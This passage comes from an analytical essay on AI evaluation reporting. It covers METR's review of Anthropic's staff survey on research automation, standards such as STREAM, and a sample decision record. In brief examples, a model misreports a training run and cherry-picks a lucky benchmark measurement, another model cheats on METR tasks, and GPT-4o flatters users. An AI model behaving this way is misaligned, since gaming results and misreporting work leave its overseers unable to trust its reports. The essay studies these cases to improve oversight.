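This objection is sound, but the trial doesn't show that the survey made the model look too weak. The programmers in the trial overestimated how much AI helped them, and staff who made the same mistake would have rated Opus 4.6 too highly. The survey also asked people to imagine three months of improvements, and forecasters have tended to underestimate improvement. These two errors would bias the result in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

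METR thought the wording might have influenced people too. Anthropic titled the form "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and opened it by telling staff that it was one of the company's main inputs on whether to rule the next safety level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR rated the wording, the sample size and the one-sided follow-up as minor issues. It had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations but had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

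Anthropic also made a plain error in counting the responses. It told METR that one of the five people it contacted had never directly answered the question for the correct threshold, but it had counted this person as a no because they were "clearly answering something different". METR said an accurate summary would be that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one didn't answer directly. METR's original review listed this as a significant issue. The updated review left it out because METR expected Anthropic to correct both this error and a passage that omitted the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the tools.

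One missing answer out of 16 changes little, but the reported figure was zero, and readers would find zero much more reassuring than "one unclear". Nobody outside the company could have found the mistake from the published text.

METR also objected to a step in the argument that didn't depend on the survey. Even if a model can't fully automate research, it could do all the programming, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction, and AI progress might speed up enormously. This may explain why METR agreed that the model couldn't automate research and that the risk was very low, but was uncertain about the claim connecting the two.

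METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the Risk Report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the fact that, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated an important field. With so many people using the model, someone would probably have noticed by then.

Much of that evidence didn't exist when Anthropic released the model. The company seems to have been right, but that doesn't show that asking 16 colleagues is a good method. A method that gives the right answer about a model well below the threshold could easily fail for one just above it.

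Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review or veto its publication. It did neither. METR had permission throughout to say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so if Anthropic had used its veto, people could have noticed that the review never appeared. METR still wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

The review came out on 8 May, about three months after the release of Opus 4.6. It covered only that model and weaker Anthropic models, and by then Anthropic had a stronger one.

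### What replaced the survey

That stronger model was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic now defined the threshold as either replacing all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically speeding up progress, for example by doubling its pace.

When Anthropic surveyed its staff again, one of the 18 respondents thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and four thought there was a 50% chance of one after three months of work on the scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as they had last time. It published the original answers without doing so, which was an improvement on the previous survey.

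Before any follow-up, 5 of 16 people had given a worrying answer about Opus 4.6. If no one was counted twice, 5 of 18 did so about a much more capable model. The samples are tiny and the questions may have differed. Still, we can't learn much about either model from a survey that gives nearly the same result for two such different models. Staff may expect more of an entry-level researcher as models improve.

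Anthropic no longer relied mainly on the survey. Its main evidence was now that it had used the model extensively in daily work and that the model didn't seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. This judgement came from the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was also one of the two people with the final say, and was based on conversations with employees and observation of their work. Anthropic believed that the judgement was well informed but admitted that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible".

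To give readers some idea of that impression, Anthropic published three failures:

- The model wrote a technical tutorial in which a user found four separate factual errors, even after asking for the facts to be checked. It also reported that a training run had finished when it had mistaken the target for the progress made.
- Asked whether Anthropic's own software accepted a certain kind of input, it confidently said yes and then, just as confidently, no. A single test, which it ran only when the user asked for one, showed that the first answer had been right.
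- After speeding up a program, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, in the hope of a lucky measurement, and recorded one as its new best.

These examples are much more useful than a count of yes and no answers, because readers can judge how serious the failures are. But Anthropic used Claude to find them in internal reports of problems, and staff then checked them. Such a search would find failures by any model or employee. Anthropic said the three examples represented wider issues that several people had been working on for months. It didn't say how often those issues occurred, or how often a new researcher does something similar.

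The company also introduced a measure of whether its models were improving faster than before. It adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's method for combining many benchmarks into one score, and drew one line through the older models' scores and another through the newer models' scores. It then divided the slope of the newer line by the slope of the older one. A ratio of 1 would mean a steady pace. The result was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the newer line began.

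Anthropic had said that finding no acceleration would make it reasonably sure that AI wasn't speeding up its research. It did find acceleration, so this measurement couldn't rule out that the threshold had been reached. The company concluded that AI wasn't responsible for a doubling and gave four reasons, which rely on judgement to different degrees.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews. The people behind the advances it could identify said they had made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic acknowledged that it could substantiate this evidence least in public, because the details were sensitive, but it gave outside reviewers more. The programmers in METR's trial are a reason for caution, since they too were judging how much AI had contributed to their own work. But they overestimated AI's contribution, and if the interviewees made the same error, AI helped even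 less than they said.

Another reason was timing. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, so the measurement couldn't be evidence against Mythos Preview itself. That is correct, but it also means the measurement can never show that a new model is safe in this respect. Evaluators have to wait for the next models, perhaps a year later, to measure what the last one did.

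Anthropic also argued that faster staff don't produce equally fast progress, because research needs computing power as well as people. Technical staff reported working about four times as fast as they would without AI. Anthropic estimated that this made overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling it would take roughly ten times as much uplift. Suppose that when staff work *u* times as fast, progress is *u*^β times as fast. If it takes *u* = 40 to double progress, then 40^β = 2 and β is about 0.19, so fourfold uplift would make progress about 1.3 times as fast. The result depends heavily on β, since fourfold uplift would double the pace if β were 0.5. Readers can't check the company's estimate of β, but if staff overestimate their own speed, as the programmers did, the real effect is even smaller.

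Finally, Anthropic followed up early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own. Each contribution was real but smaller than first thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had carried out a plan that a person had specified. This is the best use of informal judgement in the assessment, because staff made definite claims and someone went back and checked them. Anthropic pointed out that it followed up only positive claims, so nobody looked for contributions that staff had failed to credit to the model.

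The results from outside testers were more worrying. They gave the model a machine learning task based on unpublished research, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. They estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test the same things. The model also judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. The testers regarded the results as a lower bound because they had limited time, but they thought the task was unusually well suited to AI because it was easy to check.

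Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed the threshold, but held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model". It relied on judgement to reach a more reassuring conclusion than its measurement alone would suggest. Someone who thinks judgement should only raise concern would reject that conclusion, since most of the evidence for it was private.

The next models provided a partial check. On Anthropic's index, Claude Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above the trend line through the older models, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. At the old pace of 13.6 points a year, 5.8 points is about five months of progress. If AI had begun to speed up Anthropic's research dramatically, later models might have stayed that far above the line. Opus 4.7's position near the line is weak evidence against such a speed-up, because it was a less capable model and Anthropic may have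 built much of it before Mythos Preview could help.

In May, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 didn't advance beyond its most capable model, Mythos Preview, either. This comparison is a sensible shortcut, because a weaker model is unlikely to cross a threshold that a stronger one hasn't. But if the Responsible Scaling Officer was wrong about Mythos Preview, every later conclusion that relies on the comparison may be wrong too.

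Anthropic published another Risk Report in August 2026. thezvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company essentially conceded his objections in several places but left its conclusions unchanged. He also criticised the Long-Term Benefit Trust for not using its power to request an outside review of the report.

In September, the company published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The company put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. The February figure supports what the staff had said about Opus 4.6, although the index measures the work Claude led in practice, not what it could have led with better tools.

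The index has two advantages over the survey. It describes work that has happened instead of work that people imagine, and Anthropic can repeat it every month. However, somebody has to decide what counts as leading, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Those models may rate themselves too highly, or rate work differently from people. Anthropic could have staff and outside researchers rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings, and publish how often they agree.

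### What made these judgements better or worse

Judgements were easier to trust when people described things that had happened. Each claim about Mythos Preview's research contributions referred to a particular piece of work, so inspection could show that the contribution was smaller than claimed. "It isn't close to replacing our researchers" refers to no particular piece of work, so it can't be checked in this way, even when the officer saying it is sincere and well informed.

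Descriptions and surveys also need a comparison. The programmers' estimates failed because they had none, and Anthropic's list of failures would be more informative next to a list of new researchers' failures on the same tasks. For a survey, Anthropic could ask its staff the same questions about two models, one already known to be below the threshold, without saying which is which. If a third of the staff say the weaker model could replace a researcher, the company knows how many worrying answers to expect from ordinary confusion, and doesn't have to talk people out of their answers afterwards.

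How Anthropic asked the question mattered as much as whom it asked. It told staff what their answers would decide, made "under 50%" the lowest option, and asked follow-up questions only of those who were worried. A different group of 16 people would have had the same trouble with the same form. The problems with wording and follow-up raised in METR's review would take almost no effort to fix.

More experience does not always make informal judgement reliable. The programmers had years of it, and Anthropic's staff use its models every day. Experience helped the testers who sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o, because flattery shows in the conversation itself. It helps much less with a question such as how much faster a whole company is working, because nobody sees how fast the company would work without AI.

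Anthropic could at least have set a date to check its staff's judgement about Opus 4.6. It asked them about the next three months, so in May it could have asked the same 16 people whether anyone had built the better tools, what the model could do with them, and how many of the original answers had been right.

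## What a report must say when the evidence conflicts, and what published reports say

METR found the weaknesses in Anthropic's staff survey because it could see the questions and the original answers. Most people who read a system card see only the developer's conclusion and the evidence the developer chose to print. When the evidence conflicts, they need to know what the developer set aside and why, so they can judge whether it had good reasons or was just favoring the conclusion that suited it.

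### What existing standards ask for

The most detailed standard is STREAM, short for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies to develop it. It has 28 criteria and covers benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. Most of the criteria concern the test itself, such as how many questions it had and who graded the answers. The last five concern what the developer made of the results. The developer should:

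- state its conclusions about the model's abilities and risk, and explain how much each piece of evidence contributed to them
- say what evidence would have changed those conclusions, and whether it had told the public or a credible third party this beforehand
- predict how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months, as people find better ways to use it
- say how long its staff had to consider the results before the release
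- describe any notable uncertainty or disagreement about the results and how it dealt with it, or state that there was none

McCaslin and colleagues wrote an example passage for each criterion. In the passage on disagreement, three of the eight core members of an imaginary company's safety team object to a "medium" risk rating. One of them finds observations from a trial with people more worrying than the trial's numerical results, and wants a higher rating as a precaution. Three outside experts review the dispute, and two side with the majority. The company's leaders keep the rating but bring the next evaluation forward and add monitoring. Readers learn from the passage what the objection was, even though the company didn't accept it.

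In the passage on what would change the conclusion, the imaginary company would raise its risk rating if the model met any three of five conditions. One condition is that outside testers get past the model's safeguards at least 40% of the time. Another is that more than half of an expert panel think the model needs stronger safeguards. A developer can therefore decide in advance how much an informal judgement will count, without ignoring it or letting it settle the matter.

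STREAM measures how well a developer reports its evaluations, not whether it interprets them correctly. A developer could meet all five of these criteria and still reach a bad conclusion, but outsiders would be much more likely to notice.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 52 papers on AI evaluation and extracted 730 recommendations and other points. The reporting framework the team built from these has an item where evaluators should note any disputes over what a result means. But only 23 of the 730 points were mainly about presenting and interpreting results. The team also built an online platform that gathers evaluation information from existing sources. It covers only the framework items that evaluators are likely to have published, so it will rarely show a dispute that a company did not disclose.

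Staufer and colleagues proposed *Audit Cards* in 2025 to record the circumstances of an evaluation, including who the evaluators were, what access and resources they had, and who reviewed their work. If two teams report the same score on the same test, readers have more reason to rely on a team that had a month and no stake in the release than on one that had four days and hoped for another contract.

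The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which CAISI belongs to, is writing AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmarks. NIST published a first draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* reports that NIST wants evaluators to give measures of uncertainty, qualify their claims and avoid generalising too far. In their comments, researchers at Princeton University argued that accuracy isn't enough and urged NIST to pay more attention to models' reliability.

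The guide was still a draft in June 2026. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government evaluation bodies, published its own guidance, which still referred readers to the draft. NAAIMES left out red-teaming, tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks for more explanation of the decision itself. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act, and signatories with the most advanced models promise to give the EU's AI Office a model report. In it, they must justify the decision to go ahead, describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how they made the decision and whether outside evaluators contributed to it. The public may see only a summary of the report.

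US intelligence agencies have dealt with a similar problem for longer, because their analysts advise people who usually can't check the evidence. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the agencies' standards for analysis, tells analysts to distinguish the information they have from their assumptions and judgements. If an argument depends on an assumption, they should say so and explain what follows if the assumption is wrong. They should also explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones on the same subject, and report significant disagreements between agencies.

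### The fields of a decision record

An AI developer can combine these standards into a *decision record*, the part of a report that explains what the developer decided, who made the decision, what evidence they relied on and what they set aside.

The record should begin with the published result and what the developer would have done on that result alone, so that readers can see whether the developer overrode it. It should also give the result's uncertainty, the exact model version and whether safeguards were on. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, points out that if a developer emphasises results from tests with safeguards on, readers may credit the model with safety that comes from the system around it.

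A report should present contrary evidence next to the result and in as much detail. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o rated the model's powers of persuasion as "medium" because its text had marginally crossed the threshold, although its voice had stayed in the low range. OpenAI published both findings, but Samadi argues that the label may spread more easily than the qualification. If the contrary evidence is a tester's opinion, the developer should report what the tester observed and whether they had seen the score at the time.

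The report must then give the *reason for discounting* either piece of evidence. The reason has to apply to this particular result, not to benchmarks or informal judgement in general. Following the intelligence directive, the developer should list its assumptions here, separately from what it observed, and say which of them would reverse the decision if wrong.

Readers also need to know *who made the judgement and what stake they had in it*. The developer can usually give roles instead of names, but it should say who gains from a release. It should also say how much time the decision-makers had, as STREAM requires.

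Under *what was fixed before testing*, the developer should list the thresholds and weights it chose before seeing any results, and say who else had a copy. If it changed any of them later, it should explain why. McCaslin and colleagues allow such changes, because new facts may emerge, but want developers to acknowledge them.

The entry on *dissent* should state the strongest objection in terms the dissenter would accept. It should also include what the dissenter would have done instead, because someone may accept the evidence and disagree only about how much risk is tolerable.

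Finally, the developer should say *what would change the conclusion* and when it will next check. The entry should describe a result that someone could realistically obtain, such as a trial with a certain outcome, rather than just "new evidence", which is too vague to be useful.

### A completed record

The clean 520-prompt test and the tester's flag illustrate this. The arithmetic comes from the earlier example, and the other details are invented. The company wants to know whether the model gives harmful answers at an elevated rate.

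| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | We will add the stronger safeguards before release. On the test alone, we would have released the model with the standard ones. |
| Published result | The model gave no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts. We tested the release version with its filters off. |
| Contrary evidence | A tester flagged the model before she saw the score. In 4 of 30 long conversations, it gave vague help with a request that it had refused when she asked outright. None of the 4 answers met the test's definition of harmful. |
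| Why we gave the test limited weight | A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass it 59% of the time. |
| Why we gave the flag limited weight | The tester flagged 3 of the 5 earlier versions that proved riskier, but also 3 of the 20 that proved safer. |
| Assumptions | We compared harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, because the previous version's rate was about 0.05%. This gives a 44% probability of elevated risk. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, it would be 7%, and we would use the standard safeguards. |
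| Who judged, and with what interest | The heads of safety, research and product decided, nine days after the last result. All three own shares in the company, and the head of product's bonus depends on the launch date. The tester owns no shares. |
| What we fixed before testing | We set the prior odds (1 to 4), the harm rates, the tester's record and the bar for stronger safeguards (25%). An outside evaluator has held a copy since 2 March. |
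| Dissent | The head of product would use prior odds of 1 to 9, because recent versions caused no trouble. He also thinks the tester would flag 30% of safer versions. On his figures the probability is 15%, and he would release the model with the standard safeguards. |
| What would change our conclusion | About 1,700 more independent prompts without a harmful answer would bring the probability below 25%. We will run them by 1 June and publish the result. |

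Readers can see that the decision depends heavily on the assumed harm rates. The company has given a reason for its assumption, and a critic can ask how the company measured the previous version.

Readers can also test the dissent. The probability is 25.5% with the head of product's prior odds and the board's view of the tester, and 28% with the board's prior odds and his view of the tester. Both figures are above the bar, so his dissent holds only if he is right about both the prior odds and the tester. The board could settle much of the argument by looking at why recent versions caused no trouble.

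The tester's record covers only five riskier versions, so it could easily be misleading. If she had flagged two of them instead of three, the probability would be 34%, still above the bar. A more serious problem is that the test may not provide evidence about long conversations, since all its prompts are single questions. If it doesn't, the probability of elevated risk in long conversations is 50%, and the board should include such conversations in the further prompts it has planned.

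A developer without numbers like these could still complete every field in words, but it should define words such as "unlikely", as the intelligence directive does. In the directive, "unlikely" means a probability of 20% to 45% and "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. Anthropic's staff survey did not make that distinction.

### What developers reported in 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to assess the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers separately rated most of the benchmarks against each criterion, but only one made the first assessment of Google's report. All three then discussed the ratings, voted on the few remaining disagreements, and sent the ratings to the companies' safety teams for comment.

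They looked for the best example of each criterion in any of the reports. Of the 23 criteria they counted, at least one report fully met eight and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the other seven. Individual reports did much worse than this composite:

| Report | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 for one benchmark, 8 of 22 for another |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any benchmark |
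| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any benchmark |

The biggest omissions from the reports included example questions, full details of elicitation and a concrete statement of what would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain how it would combine results from several tests. OpenAI said in its safety framework that it had "indicative thresholds", but didn't include them in its report.

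Reed and colleagues also showed how an omission can change a reader's conclusion. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six tests with those of its earlier models, but not with those of human experts. When the researchers added experts' scores, the model was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, so that comparison favours the model. Even so, a safety team would make different decisions if told that the model was about as good as an expert than if told only that it was better than earlier models.

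In OpenAI's report on o3, the model and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that required picking one correct answer, so o3 seemed to be no improvement. In a harder format, which requires identifying every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have been saturated. OpenAI's report named the format but didn't explain that it might hide a difference between the models. SecureBio, which created the test, published its recommendation to use the harder format only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it, but OpenAI could have warned readers that the format it used was easier.

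All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and companies hadn't seen the standard when they wrote their reports, which are good reasons not to treat the scores as grades. But anyone can check the reports for the omissions. The sample also leaves out the worst cases, because the researchers chose companies whose reports were detailed enough to compare. Some other developers had published no report on their flagship models, or almost nothing about these tests.

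Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, argues more broadly that the same three companies usually don't explain why their results show that a model is safe, even when the results look alarming.

OpenAI, for example, said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but hadn't reached that point. Of the four biology tests it reported for o3, the model almost saturated one and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't say what result would have put the model over the threshold. It also said its models couldn't do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges to be dangerous, although Deep Research had solved 70% of them.

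Stein-Perlman found similar gaps elsewhere. Google DeepMind mentioned open-ended red-teaming in biology but shared only the results of multiple-choice tests. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below the threshold for stronger biological safeguards, and repeatedly noted that it was less capable than Opus 4. But that comparison doesn't show that Sonnet 4 is safe, because Opus 4 may itself be dangerous.

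Developers can also drop an inconvenient judgement from one report to the next. Anthropic said in its Claude Sonnet 3.7 report that a set of biology tests was saturated and could no longer rule anything out. It used those tests again in its Claude 4 report without repeating or withdrawing that statement. There may have been a good reason, but readers had no way to know. If Anthropic had followed the intelligence directive's rule about explaining changes in judgement, it would have had to give the reason.

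Stein-Perlman also shows how much an unexplained choice of scoring can matter. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, with one attempt. It later allowed several attempts and reported about 0.72. Someone who saw only the first figure would have badly underestimated what a user willing to retry could achieve.

He admits to choosing his examples of poor elicitation selectively, so they don't show how common the problem is. The missing explanation also doesn't mean the conclusion was wrong, since OpenAI's staff may have had good reasons to think that o3 was below the threshold. But the critique shows that readers couldn't tell whether those reasons were good, and Reed and colleagues independently found the same gap with a more systematic method.

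One commenter asked who gets to decide what counts as a good evaluation. That is a problem for anyone who wants regulators to enforce standards of test quality. It matters less for Stein-Perlman's main request, which is that companies report their results, how they interpret them and what would change their minds. A company can do this by its own standards, which others can then dispute.

### What has changed since

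Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the STREAM comparison for 2026's system cards, so the evidence about progress is piecemeal. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 partly supports this, since it disclosed the worrying answers in its staff surveys and let METR publish reviews that criticised its reasoning.

Anthropic has moved away from saying what would change its conclusion. Samadi notes that under its new policy the company says it can't specify in advance exactly which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. That may be honest, since its old thresholds had stopped working. But the gap that Reed and colleagues found is now harder to fill, because readers can't compare the outcome with anything the company said beforehand.

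Reed and colleagues anticipated this problem. They accept that a developer may prefer to weigh everything together, and that it can't easily register that process in advance. They still think the developer should publish an indicative set of results that would signal a much higher risk than it expects, without promising to follow it. Anthropic could do this in its Risk Reports without bringing back fixed thresholds. It might say that it would expect to change its mind about automated research if Claude led most of a month's research projects and staff rated the results as good as their own.

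Outside the dangerous-capability sections of system cards, reporting is still very thin. In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues applied their platform to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Most published results therefore have no second result to compare with, so readers can't see whether the evidence conflicts.

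In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the platform's 5% margin. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because the margin is the same for a benchmark with 50 questions as for one with 5,000. Differences in set-up will explain some of the rest, but readers usually can't tell which, because for 96.5% of the results the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as how much randomness the evaluators allowed in the model's answers.

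The gap was worse when developers reported on their own models. For 180 pairings that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers gave none of these basic settings and the outsiders gave about a sixth. None of the benchmark records linked to a plan that the evaluators had registered in advance. The platform draws on existing databases, so it may miss details that a company printed only in a long system card, but a buyer or regulator who relied on those databases would miss them too.

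### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of how to report a conflict that the evaluator can't resolve. METR tried to measure the model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated on some of the tasks, so METR published three time horizons, each treating the cheating differently, and said that none was a robust measurement.

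How evaluators treat cheating can matter a lot. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person eight hours. It succeeds without cheating 40 times, succeeds by cheating 20 times and fails 40 times.

| How the evaluator treats the 20 cheating attempts | Success rate on eight-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 40 of 100, or 40% | Shorter than eight hours |
| As successes | 60 of 100, or 60% | Longer than eight hours |
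| Leaves them out | 40 of 80, or 50% | Eight hours |

All three rows describe the same 100 attempts. None of the treatments is always right, because the evaluator doesn't know what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. It might have solved all 20 tasks or none of them. Leaving those 20 attempts out assumes it would have done as well on them as on the others, which is unlikely if it cheats mainly when a task is too hard.

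By publishing three figures, METR made the range part of its finding. If it had chosen one and explained the choice in a footnote, people would have repeated the figure without the footnote. Publishing all three also let readers choose the one that suited their purpose. Someone who wants to use the model for honest work should count cheating as failure, but someone trying to rule out a dangerous ability should be wary of doing so, because a model that cheats may also be able to do the task properly.

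METR could leave the conflict open because it didn't have to decide whether to release the model. A developer does have to decide, but it could publish the same three figures and say which one it acted on. If the model were below a threshold on two of the figures and above it on the third, the developer would have to state this in the decision record and explain why it didn't act on the most worrying figure.

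### What full disclosure costs

Developers have reasons not to publish all this. The most serious is that details can help people who want to cause harm. A full account of how testers got a model to explain a dangerous procedure would also show others how to do it. Even reporting that a model is good at a particular step could draw attention to that step. Published test questions can also leak into training data, and a company may not want competitors to learn how it gets the best performance from a model.

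McCaslin and colleagues answer that a developer should leave the sensitive details out of its report, give them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and include the third party's statement instead. Under STREAM, a developer that does this loses no credit for the omission. Reed and colleagues add that a developer can black out a pathogen's name in an example question, and that publishing one question contaminates a test far less than publishing all of them.

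A third party's statement works well for the details of a test, because the third party can say whether the testers were skilled and tried hard enough. It works less well for the final judgement, because an endorsement means little if the third party wasn't free to object. A developer that relies on such a statement should therefore also publish the terms the third party worked under. The fields on dissent, interests and prior commitments rarely contain anything that would help an attacker, so secrecy is a weak reason to leave them out.

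Reporting also takes time, and developers write their reports on tight commercial schedules, often while several teams are still testing. Reuel and colleagues note that checklists create a lot of work, repeat what is already in system cards and have had little uptake in the past. Their platform therefore collects information automatically, though it cannot collect reasons that nobody wrote down. McCaslin and colleagues try to limit the work with a three-page template, and let developers explain their interpretation once for a whole group of tests.

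A decision record would take even less time if developers wrote one only when the evidence conflicted. Most of its contents should already be in the decision-makers' notes. If the decision-makers can't say what evidence they discounted or who disagreed, that is a more serious problem for the company than the time spent writing the report.

Candid reporting also exposes a company to criticism. The companies that Reed and colleagues and Stein-Perlman criticised were among those that had published the most, while critics had no text to quote from developers that published nothing. A lawyer might also use a written dissent against the company after an accident. If staff expect that, they may stop writing down their objections, and the company would lose the warnings it most needs.

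Critics can reduce the first problem by listing the companies that publish nothing alongside those that publish incomplete reports. STREAM's "partially satisfied" category also gives companies some credit for an honest attempt. To protect staff, a company can publish what the dissenters thought and how many there were without naming them, as the imaginary company in STREAM does. In a team of eight, colleagues will still be able to tell who dissented. The company could also let staff register an objection directly with an outside evaluator, who would check that the published summary was fair.

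The risk of lawsuits is harder to remove, but a company that hides contrary evidence also takes a risk. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. A company determined to deceive could also falsify a decision record, but this would be harder if an outside body already held a dated copy of its thresholds and its testers' first impressions.
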